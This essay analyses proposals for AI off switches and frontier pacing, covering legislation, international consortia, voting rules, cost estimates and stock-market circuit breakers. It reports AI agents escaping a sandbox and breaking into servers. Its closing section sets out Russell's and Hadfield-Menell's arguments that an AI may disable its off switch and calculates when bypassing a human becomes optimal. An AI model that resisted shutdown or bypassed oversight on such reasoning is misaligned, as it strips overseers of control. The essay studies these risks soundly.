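*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would extend beyond the release of finished models. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government would be able to block risky training. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

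Unlike the other powers, the waiting period would apply without anyone having to sound an alarm. Evaluators would have two or three months to study the model before its developer could use it to speed up further research. If they found a danger, officials could intervene before the developer had built a successor. The model could still do harm in the meantime, because the waiting period would not prevent its ordinary use.

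Anthropic has begun with smaller, voluntary steps. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and that it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei suggests for the law. Anthropic can abandon both steps if a competitor gets ahead.

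Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Other proposals in Washington are stricter or would give the federal government more power. A Senate draft bill from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

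### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that has come to serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. A large developer can afford evaluators, security teams and lawyers, but if the law requires them, a smaller competitor may never enter the market.

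Amodei had faced this accusation before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown, he writes that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when accused of regulatory capture. That is a statement of good intentions, which someone who distrusts Anthropic has no reason to accept. A better reply is to explain what the rules would do.

Some of these rules would hurt the leading companies most, so a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose them. A developer with a much stronger model than before would have to wait 60 to 90 days, which gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader could lose much of its advantage during the wait. A threshold of computing power would also exempt most small developers.

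Sacks's charge is stronger against the requirements for testing and security, which would cost a newcomer with one model about as much as a company with billions in revenue. Anthropic would also benefit from a high threshold for government orders, and it already works with the evaluators who might do the compulsory testing. Congress could deal with much of this by paying for the tests from a levy on revenue and giving developers no say in who evaluates them. A supporter's self-interest isn't a reason to reject outside supervision, especially as the alternative in the accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

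### A single international laboratory

A country's power to halt AI development applies only within its borders. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published in 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a consortium that would be the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most mental tasks. The consortium would focus on safety, have some of the strictest security on Earth and share the benefits among its member countries.

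*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) combines the consortium with a worldwide limit on computing power. Nobody outside the consortium could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about the scale of the original ChatGPT and a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill. In a range below that limit, developers would have to prove their models safe to the consortium or to a regulator it had approved. Smaller projects would be unaffected. Miotti objects that voluntary company policies instead let development continue until an auditor shows that it is dangerous.

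The consortium would also maintain an emergency halt. Regulators would watch continuously for dangerous developments, raise an alarm if the risk passed an agreed level, and then stop the training or withdraw the model. Miotti proposes drills in which officials would measure how long it took to interrupt a training run or cut off access to a model, and check whether they could reach the developers and data centres. Such drills are sensible at any scale, and a realistic one might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before it failed in September.

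The consortium would see far more than any evaluator does today, because it would do the research itself, and it could order a halt anywhere in its members' territory. But it is unclear who could restrain the consortium. If its model escaped or a few powerful members took control of it, no other laboratory would have comparable technology to respond with. Democratic governments would in principle oversee the consortium, but the secrecy that protects its laboratory from thieves would also make it harder for parliaments to supervise. Its founders would also have to persuade the leading countries and companies to give up their own advanced projects, and no country has agreed to that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement to halt the most dangerous work, but that too is only a proposal.

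### Control over compute, with states as a check

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) is meant to gain the benefits of central control while leaving states able to resist it. It would place most of the world's frontier compute in a small number of monitored facilities under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. At first the organisation would make decisions like the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The Community's six member countries accepted a common authority that could bind them without each government's consent to every decision.

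Both the organisation and individual states would monitor AI development, and both could stop it. The organisation would restrict access to the chips and models it controlled. States would start with collective off switches and could escalate, in an extreme case, to one country intervening alone. One way to build a collective switch would be a chip licence that several countries have to sign, as in Petrie's design.

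The strategy extends an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang modelled on nuclear deterrence. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's summary, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face the threat of preventive sabotage by its rivals. MSADS would add an organisation, shared monitoring and milder steps, so that sabotage became a last resort.

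To guard against tyranny, both the organisation and the states would have the power to halt AI systems. If the organisation's leaders tried to use its computing power to dominate the world, states could cut them off, and if one state built a secret project, the organisation and the other states could act against it. This answers the main objection to MAGIC, but the more parties can stop a system without anyone's agreement, the more often one of them will do so by mistake or for advantage. A country that had fallen behind might declare an emergency to stop the leading country. A government hosting the facilities could also expel the inspectors and keep the chips. It would gain less if the chips needed licences from abroad to run, provided its engineers couldn't remove the licence check.

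### How many keys should it take?

Any shared switch needs a rule for how many parties must agree. Suppose five key-holders vote independently on whether to halt. Each votes to halt with probability 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.02 in a false alarm.

If one vote is enough, the halt fails in a real emergency only when all five people fail to act. The probability of that is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.001 per cent. If all five must vote, the halt succeeds with a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent, and fails about 41 per cent of the time. If a majority of three is needed, the halt fails when no more than two people act. The probabilities of none, exactly one and exactly two acting are 0.00001, 0.00045 and 0.0081, which add up to about 0.9 per cent. The same method gives the probability of a wrongful halt.

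| Votes needed to halt | Real emergencies missed | False alarms that cause a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 8% | under 0.0001% |
| 5 | 41% | almost none |

Requiring unanimity for an emergency stop is clearly a bad rule, even with reliable people. The choice between requiring two votes and three is closer, and depends on how common false alarms are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. If there were a thousand false alarms for every real emergency, requiring two votes would produce about four wrongful halts per real emergency, while requiring three would produce fewer than one per ten real emergencies. Two votes would still be the better rule if missing an emergency were more than about 465 times as harmful as a wrongful halt. That is plausible for a system that might escape human control, but not for a chatbot with a minor fault.

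The rule can also require fewer votes to start a halt than to extend it. One key-holder might be able to stop a system for a day, after which it would resume unless three of the five had voted to extend the halt. The system would be stopped in almost every real emergency, and most wrongful halts would end within a day. The key-holders would also have a day to gather evidence while the system was stopped, which they would not have if starting a halt took a majority. A day's outage could still be very expensive for hospitals or banks, so letting one person impose it would suit a research run better than a public service.

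All of these figures depend heavily on the key-holders making mistakes independently, and those who rely on the same evaluator will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the evaluator overlooks one real emergency in twenty, and nobody votes to halt without a warning. The one-vote rule then misses 5 per cent of emergencies instead of 0.001 per cent, even if the key-holders are as reliable as before when warned. Likewise, if a misleading report convinces everyone in one false alarm out of a hundred, the three-vote rule produces about 130 times as many wrongful halts. If all five key-holders always vote alike, they do no better than one person under any voting rule, missing 10 per cent of emergencies and wrongly halting in 2 per cent of false alarms.

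Adding key-holders therefore helps little unless they have separate sources of information. An evaluator inside the company, a government agency with its own tests and a foreign institute with its own access would be better than five officials reading the same redacted report. Ideally, the key-holders would also answer to different people, because political pressure can produce identical votes as easily as bad evidence can.

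Requiring unanimity makes a halt easiest, rather than hardest, when the key-holders sign to let a system continue, as they would with a chip licence. If all five must sign, one refusal stops the system. If one signature is enough, the system stops only if all five refuse. Under a majority rule, it takes three key-holders to stop the system in either case. A treaty that requires "the agreement of all parties" could therefore let any one party stop the system or let any one party block a halt, depending on whether the parties must agree to run the system or to stop it.

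A key-holder who can't be reached counts against a halt if stopping requires votes, but in favour of one if continuing requires signatures. Suppose the chips need a new licence twice a day, and each of five signers misses one renewal in a hundred for reasons such as illness or a broken connection. If all five must sign, the system stops by accident about every ten days. If three signatures are enough, it stops by accident about once in 140 years, provided the signers' absences are unrelated. Requiring all five signatures would also let any one country shut down everyone's AI by withholding its own, and it could threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or territory.

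## The argument for a standing off switch, and the objections

It only matters who holds the keys if an off switch is worth keeping ready at all. The argument for a standing switch, one that people build and maintain before they need it, has four premises:

1. An AI system could cause severe harm quickly.
2. Nobody could undo some of that harm.
3. A stop prepared in advance would prevent more of it than an improvised one.
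4. The switch costs less than the harm it averts.

The argument needs all four premises. Someone who considers AI extremely dangerous can still oppose the switch because it might not work or shutdowns might do more damage than the AI.

### How fast, and how severe?

The two-day break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best evidence of how fast AI can attack. Extortionists have also used Anthropic's Claude against organisations in 17 countries, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, thinks AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). If he is right, each new model helps attackers more than defenders, at least for a while.

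There is much less evidence of severe harm. None of the incidents that led to calls for a switch in 2026 came close to the disasters that its supporters fear. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists describe a rogue AI that disables air traffic control while planes are in the air, attacks the electricity grid and changes the passwords on its own servers, and dismiss the scenario as science fiction and a bad basis for policy. The German broadcaster DW mentions unsubstantiated claims that the July break-in was a publicity stunt for Hugging Face.

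The publicity theory is hard to believe, since OpenAI has published a long technical account that embarrasses the company. The complaint about science fiction is fairer, but the July agents had several of the abilities a much worse attack would need. They escaped from a restricted environment, stole credentials and entered someone else's servers. A hospital or a water company may be less well defended than an AI platform, so it is reasonable to expect that an AI system could do very expensive damage within days. The July incident is only weak evidence that one could end civilisation.

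### Harm that nobody can undo

Most digital damage is repairable. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, and a company with good backups can restore a deleted database. But some harm is permanent, such as deaths, published medical records, and model weights that someone has copied and passed on.

Waiting for better evidence is more dangerous when the harm could be permanent, because compensating the victims of a late decision would not repair it. But a mistaken halt usually ends when someone switches the system back on.

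The contrast isn't perfect, because a mistaken halt can also do permanent harm. A patient may die if a hospital's software stops at the wrong moment. Some permanent harms, such as the spread of copied weights, also leave the switch unable to stop the system, so a halt would have to come before they happen, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weaker.

### A prepared stop against an improvised one

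Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that developers should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". A sceptic could answer that the government got Fable taken offline in June without one. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein found no coherent legal framework behind the order, yet Fable was offline within about nine hours of officials' first call to Anthropic.

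A sceptic can also argue that a standing switch would help only in cases between two extremes. It isn't needed if a company holds every copy of a model and obeys orders, because an improvised stop would work, and it fails if the weights are already on unknown machines abroad.

However, those cases may be common. A nine-hour response is quick for a government but slow when an agent is breaking into servers. OpenAI's Control Room now needs 35 seconds for a shutdown, whereas in September a run continued for two and a half hours after its automatic shutdown failed. Preparation also makes milder measures possible, such as the classifier that later allowed Fable to return.

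The September failure also shows that a prepared switch can fail when people need it. The rogue AI in the Washington Examiner's example has locked its controllers out, so a switch that depended on their passwords would be useless. A second method that doesn't use the same software, such as having someone cut the power by hand, would help. This leaves open whether an advanced AI would try to prevent its own shutdown.

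### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation shows how the costs and benefits might compare. All its figures are assumptions.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so a standing off switch that cuts it by 30 per cent is worth $3 billion a year. Suppose also that upkeep costs $0.5 billion a year, and that one mistaken halt every ten years costs $10 billion, or $1 billion a year on average. The switch then yields a net gain of $1.5 billion a year.

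With three mistaken halts in ten years, their average cost rises to $3 billion a year, and the annual gain becomes a loss of $0.5 billion. The switch breaks even at one mistaken halt every four years.

The 30 per cent has to be the improvement over an improvised stop. If an improvised stop would have achieved half of it, the standing switch adds only 15 per cent, worth $1.5 billion a year. Upkeep and one mistaken halt per decade would cancel out that benefit.

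Upkeep may cost more than assumed in the sum. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warns that developers might find a kill switch hard to implement. People also need to monitor models to know when to use the switch. At OpenAI's rate of roughly 20 per cent of the computing power monitored, $0.5 billion would pay for monitoring only $2.5 billion worth of inference. Companies have other reasons to monitor their models, though, so counting the whole cost against the switch would be unfair.

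The result depends just as much on the chance of a disaster. If that chance is half a per cent a year, the switch breaks even at one mistaken halt per decade, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. The rate of mistaken halts is easier to measure. A company or agency could run its alarms for a year without connecting them to the switch, and count how often they would have stopped a harmless system.

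### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make a stronger argument for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want a switch that could halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary.

They compare four possible futures on four risks. One is that humanity loses control of its future to AI, which is much worse than a company losing control of one system. The others are misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and "lock-in", in which harmful conditions such as a worldwide authoritarian regime become permanent.

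| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light-Touch is close to the situation in April 2026, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Companies make most of the decisions, race each other and eventually release very capable open-weight models. Defenders would have to keep up with everyone who misuses these models. Barnett and Scher think this is unrealistic for biological weapons, because such weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

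In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than experts at everything, and uses it to control AI development elsewhere. Central control would limit misuse, but the race would leave little time for safety work, and China might threaten war to prevent an American victory. MIRI adds that the victory wouldn't last, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

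In Threat of Sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rival states deter each other. This works only if laboratories are secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but open enough for rival governments to see the work and disrupt it.

Barnett and Scher favour a scenario in which countries build the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and later use it. The countries might begin with an emergency response, then move to a pause of months or years, and then to a moratorium that could last decades while researchers learn to build advanced AI safely. Narrow AI for biology and medicine would probably remain legal.

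The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the comparison seems to favour the halt. The halt's low ratings appear to describe one that works. If an attempt failed, for instance because one country secretly broke the agreement, it could involve much of the risk of war and loss of control that the table assigns to other scenarios. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the disadvantages, but the four ratings don't reflect that difficulty.

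### Why build the switch before agreeing to use it?

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that there isn't enough political will for a halt, so they mainly ask governments to preserve the option of one. Building the infrastructure could take years, and a disaster might come without a smaller accident to warn people first. The monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous models, so they think people who don't share their fear of extinction should support it too. A first version could work only inside the United States.

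They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that countries sometimes give up a dangerous technology together. They concede that neither is a close match. AI will be extremely useful, commercially and militarily, before it reaches the point where they think progress has to stop, so countries that joined a halt would give up far more than they did with refrigerants.

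A reader must accept a good deal to follow MIRI all the way to a long halt:

- People can build AI that exceeds humans at every intellectual task, probably within years or decades, and it would go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than ten years.
- Giving such systems safe goals is a hard technical problem that more time would help to solve.
- Defensive technology won't keep up with the attacks that AI makes possible.
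- Nobody can make the other three scenarios safe enough.
- Countries can agree on a long halt and enforce it.

The difficulty of giving AI safe goals is the most important of these. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) asserts that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". On that view, it doesn't matter whether the United States or China wins the race, because neither could control what it built. Someone who believes a careful leading laboratory could control its system has a reason to prefer a national project, or to let that laboratory keep its lead.

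Someone can be much less pessimistic and still support building a switch. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who called a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number. In April 2024 he put the risk at more than 50 per cent. The lower figure is about half a per cent a year. Even if extinction counted only as the loss of one year's world output, roughly $100 trillion, the expected loss would be $500 billion a year. A switch that reduced that loss by a hundredth would be worth $5 billion a year, more than the $3 billion in the earlier calculation.

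That calculation doesn't justify a long halt. Stopping frontier AI for decades would delay medical and economic benefits worth far more than $5 billion a year, so a supporter of such a halt needs either a much higher estimate of the danger or strong confidence that the extra time would remove it.

Political agreement is the other weak point. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should be paused, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. The poll shows considerable public support for a halt, but only in one country. Barnett and Scher themselves say that the hardest obstacle to building the switch is getting support from key decision makers.

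They also write that it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity can stop AI development when it decides to. But humanity would act through particular officials, and many critics object to giving officials that ability.

### A weapon against rivals and critics

Whoever controls an off switch can threaten an AI company with it. A government might use it to punish a company that has refused a request, or a competitor might persuade officials just before an important launch that a rival's model is dangerous.

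American officials have already tried to punish an AI company through a law meant for other purposes. TechRound reports that after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons, the Defense Department blacklisted the company under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. A federal judge found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Officials willing to use a procurement law this way might also be willing to declare an emergency.

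CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that Lieu's bill would give the federal cybersecurity agency far too much discretion, and questions whether any foreign government would want to run American AI agents that Washington could turn off. As with switches in chips, the power could put off foreign buyers and attract hackers even if no official ever abused it.

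Supporters can reply that officials acted against Anthropic without a kill switch law, using a procurement law and an export law. A specific law could at least limit what officials can do. Mike Litvinenko, who runs the company Eximion, told TechRound that the power should go to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight.

However, Lieu's bill would leave Commerce's export powers in place, so an official who couldn't meet the standard for an emergency order could try an export order again. The reply would be much stronger if Congress also made the new procedure the only legal way to order an emergency shutdown.

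Ryoji Morii, the founder of Insynergy, warned in the same article that authority invites abuse if it is too concentrated, but if it is too diffuse it "becomes useless in the very moments it is supposed to ...".

### Mostly false alarms

Even careful and honest officials would make mistakes, because they would have to order an emergency stop before the facts were clear. If emergencies are rare, most stops may be mistaken.

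The earlier calculation assumed one real disaster every hundred years and one mistaken halt every ten years, which makes ten mistaken halts for each real disaster. The switch still produces a gain on average, but ten out of every eleven shutdowns would prevent nothing. After seeing several mistaken halts, officials might hesitate in a real emergency, or Congress might abolish the power.

Barnett and Scher recognise that false alarms could be harmful, and leave open how to balance them against missed emergencies. A standing switch can be more sensitive in some settings than in others. A false alarm in a research run wastes some computing time, so the alarm there can be sensitive. A switch that affects hundreds of millions of users needs much better evidence, or a first step so mild that a mistake does little harm.

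### People who depend on the model

Several technology failures in November 2026 gave some idea of the disruption a sudden loss of service can cause. Nobody found that AI had caused them, and the government and the companies involved reported no evidence of a cyberattack. On 11 November a fault interrupted Microsoft's email and other workplace tools around the world. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that two days later a failure in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. On 16 November a software bug delayed transactions at the bank JPMorgan Chase.

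In each case engineers were trying to restore the service as fast as they could. During an ordered halt they would have to keep it off until officials were satisfied, which took more than two weeks in Fable's case. CyberScoop notes that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems. If many organisations depend on the same model, a halt would disrupt all of them at once, and those with the same backup would then overload it.

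Lieu's bill only partly addresses the damage that a shutdown could cause. When writing rules about the graduated measures that companies must be able to take, the secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't repeat that duty for emergency orders. An order has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers the danger from the AI but not the damage from switching it off. Congress could fix this by requiring officials to weigh both.

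The objection is also a reason to prepare for a shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations must have a plan for it. Such a plan would also be useful in an ordinary outage, so only part of its cost should be counted against the switch. A hospital that can't function for a day without a particular model is already taking a serious risk, whether or not anyone can turn the model off.

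Preparation helps less if officials halt several companies' models at once, because customers then can't move to a competitor. MIRI's worldwide halt would have this problem if it stopped models already in use. Stopping only new training would leave existing services running, but it wouldn't stop a dangerous model already in use.

### False assurance

A switch could make people less safe if it led them to take more risks. A company that trusts its switch might run more dangerous tests, and a government that has passed a kill switch law might believe it has dealt with the problem.

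The effect wouldn't have to be large. In the calculation, the switch prevents 30 per cent of the expected loss. If confidence in the switch raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to about 1.43 per cent, the extra risk would cancel that benefit, even before counting upkeep or mistaken halts. There is no good evidence of how much extra risk companies would take.

TechRound calls a legal kill switch without the technical means to enforce it "a declaration rather than a control". Andrellos Mitchell, an attorney who spoke to TechRound, pointed to the problem of copied weights and would prefer independent real-time audits backed by enforcement. The Washington Examiner article favours rigorous testing, systems designed to be secure and infrastructure that can withstand an attack. These would help against human hackers as well as rogue AI.

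A national switch also can't stop a foreign company's model at its source. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The headline quotes the argument that superintelligence built in the United States would overrun Britain regardless. That is a good reason not to rely on a British switch alone, but a weaker one for not having a switch at all, since Britain could still use it against a model running in British data centres.

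None of the alternatives does the same job as a switch. Testing makes an emergency less likely but doesn't end one, and an auditor who finds a dangerous system still needs someone to stop it. The best response to the worry about false assurance is therefore to disclose the switch's limits. A law could require companies to publish which copies of a model their switch can't reach and how it performed in the last drill. Gavin Newsom, who raised the worry about false assurance when he vetoed California's bill in 2024, seems to think a switch can be worthwhile. According to a link in the overview by Feldgoise and colleagues, he issued an executive order in September 2026 to help create one.

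### Does the word "switch" mislead?

Dylan Baker, who would drop the switch metaphor, told Hall that talk of a "slowdown" is "reductive" too.

Unlike a light, a large AI service has no single point of control, no simple on and off positions and no obvious owner, and switching it back on doesn't restore everything. Thinking of an off switch as a light switch also focuses attention on the moment of pressing it, although the main failure in July was that people didn't understand what they were seeing. Baker and Eran Kahana of Stanford both named better monitoring as a key to catching incidents before they get out of hand.

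The term "kill switch" is misleading and could lead to a bad law. If a statute required only a kill switch in every advanced model, a company might comply by adding a button that stopped inference but did not disable the agent's credentials or the programs it had installed elsewhere.

Different incidents also call for different measures. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a company could stop a malicious customer by blocking an internet address or an account, but might need several broader measures, and help from others, against an agent that had escaped without its knowledge. Baker's objection is therefore a good reason for laws to list actions and the people responsible for them, as Lieu's bill already does despite its misleading title. The objection doesn't show that preparing those actions is a mistake.

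### What trading halts can teach

Stock exchanges have used preset emergency stops for decades, and these stops come in steps. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading across the United States market for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall brings another 15-minute halt. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m., but a 20 per cent fall at any time ends trading for the day. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, so trouble with one company needn't stop the whole market.

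The 7 per cent rule halted the market four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 9 March the index reached the limit about four minutes after the opening. It recovered a little when trading resumed, then closed 7.6 per cent down. On 16 March it reached the limit one second after the opening and closed 12 per cent down. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm.

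The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging a system its own members had helped to run. Also, nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. But *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, published by the exchanges' trade body, examined detailed trading data and also found that prices steadied and trading became cheaper after the halts.

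Critics of preset triggers worry that they can cause the panic they are meant to prevent. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) explains that investors who see the market approaching a limit may rush to sell before it closes. China introduced trading halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they had twice closed the market early. Trading paused after a 5 per cent fall and ended for the day after a 7 per cent fall, so a further drop of two points after the pause was enough to close the market. In the American data from 2020, however, traders tended to hold back just before a halt. The Chinese case suggests that the limits shouldn't be too close together and that the first shouldn't be too easy to reach. The American working group rejected a 5 per cent limit because it would be too easy to reach.

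Exchanges also rehearse their halts. The American market does this four times a year, and preparations for a test in June 2019 revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening on the day after a full closure. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the same month that real halts occurred. The working group also recommended that a separate organisation calculate the S&P 500 independently, so that a fault in one calculation couldn't disable the trigger. An AI company could copy both practices by rehearsing restarts as well as stops and having a second monitoring system that doesn't depend on the first.

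The comparison with stock markets has limits. Everyone in the market can see the index, while no single public number measures how dangerous an AI system is at a given moment. Stock markets also close every night, so their users are used to interruptions, whereas many customers expect an AI service to run all the time.

### Hard or graduated?

A hard off switch stops more of the harm when the alarm is real, and costs more when it is false. Suppose a graduated response prevents only 20 per cent of the expected loss in the earlier sum, because some disasters continue while officials try milder steps. Suppose also that a mistaken step costs $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and upkeep is the same. The yearly results compare as follows:

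| Mistaken halts in ten years | Hard off switch | Graduated response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.5 billion gain | $1.5 billion gain |
| 1 | $1.5 billion gain | $1.3 billion gain |
| 2 | $0.5 billion gain | $1.1 billion gain |
| 3 | $0.5 billion loss | $0.9 billion gain |

On these assumptions, the hard switch is better only if mistakes happen less than once every eight years. A graduated response is much less sensitive to mistakes, which is an advantage while nobody knows how accurate the alarms will be.

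A company still should not start with the mildest response every time. Slowing down a model that is copying its own weights to an outside server only makes the copying take longer, so the company should preset a full stop for that case and for any attempt to disable the monitoring. If a jailbreak exposes one dangerous ability in a public model, disabling that ability will usually be enough, and customers can keep using the rest of the service while engineers fix the flaw.

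## Whether an advanced AI would leave its switch alone

In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Any off switch, hard or graduated, works only if the machine leaves it alone. Whether a very capable AI would do so depends largely on its goals and on how well it plans.

### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

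Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, it fails. A sufficiently intelligent machine would know this, so it would disable the switch as part of fetching the coffee, even if nobody had programmed it to fear death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits Stephen Omohundro with the general version of this argument, from 2008, in which staying in operation is an instrumental goal, a step that helps with almost any other goal. Geoffrey Hinton similarly thinks AI may derive subgoals that endanger people even if nobody intends any harm, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026).

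The argument depends on the assumption that the system chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal, and that a shutdown would get in the way of that goal. The system must also know about the switch and be able to disable it without giving up too much. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 points to the system, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will stop it first. Disabling the switch is then worth up to 5 points. A system that plans this way would disable the switch if the effort and the risk of discovery lowered its expected score by less than that gain.

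The incentive is therefore tiny for a chatbot that answers one question in a few seconds, but much larger for the kind of agent companies are now trying to build, which works on a project for weeks.

Sceptics reply that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert as an example of this view. The sceptics are right that AI systems did not evolve under the pressures that gave animals a survival instinct, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on such an instinct.

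An experiment in simple video games shows how self-preservation can arise even when nobody trains for it. Researchers trained agents to seek out unfamiliar situations. The agents learned to avoid dying, even though death only returned them to the start of the game, because the start had become too familiar. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer cites this as early experimental support for the argument.

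A better sceptical reply is that today's models may not have the kind of fixed goals Russell describes. Conitzer points out that the goal in a language model's prompt is only one of the influences on its output. A model might abandon a task halfway for no clear reason, and it might accept a shutdown just as readily. But an instruction to accept shutdown is also only one influence among several, which makes the model's obedience less reliable.

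### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what kind of AI would have a reason to keep its switch working. Their off-switch game has two players, a human and an AI. The AI is considering an action and wants to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action would help. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which is worth zero;
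- defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the AI believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the human always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is 2 points more, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

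Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e*, or 9 − 11*e*. This exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the human errs more often than that, the AI does best by bypassing the switch, even though its only goal is to serve the human's interests.

In general, the AI's incentive to defer is the expected value of the outcome after the human decides, minus the value of acting at once or of switching off, whichever is higher. If the human is perfectly rational, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

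The result depends on the AI treating the human's decision as evidence about the action. If the switch went off at random, waiting would give the AI no useful information. With a 10 per cent chance of a random stop, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, less than the 7 from acting at once. An AI that regards its supervisors as a source of random interruptions therefore has a reason to work around them.

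Confidence also weakens the AI's incentive to leave its switch alone. The table uses the same payoffs but varies how likely the AI thinks the action is to be harmful.

| AI's estimate of the chance of harm | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2% |

An AI that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human, and does worse if the human ever makes a mistake. Sometimes people would want the AI not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But as AI systems become more capable, they may come to regard adults as similarly unfit to control the switch.

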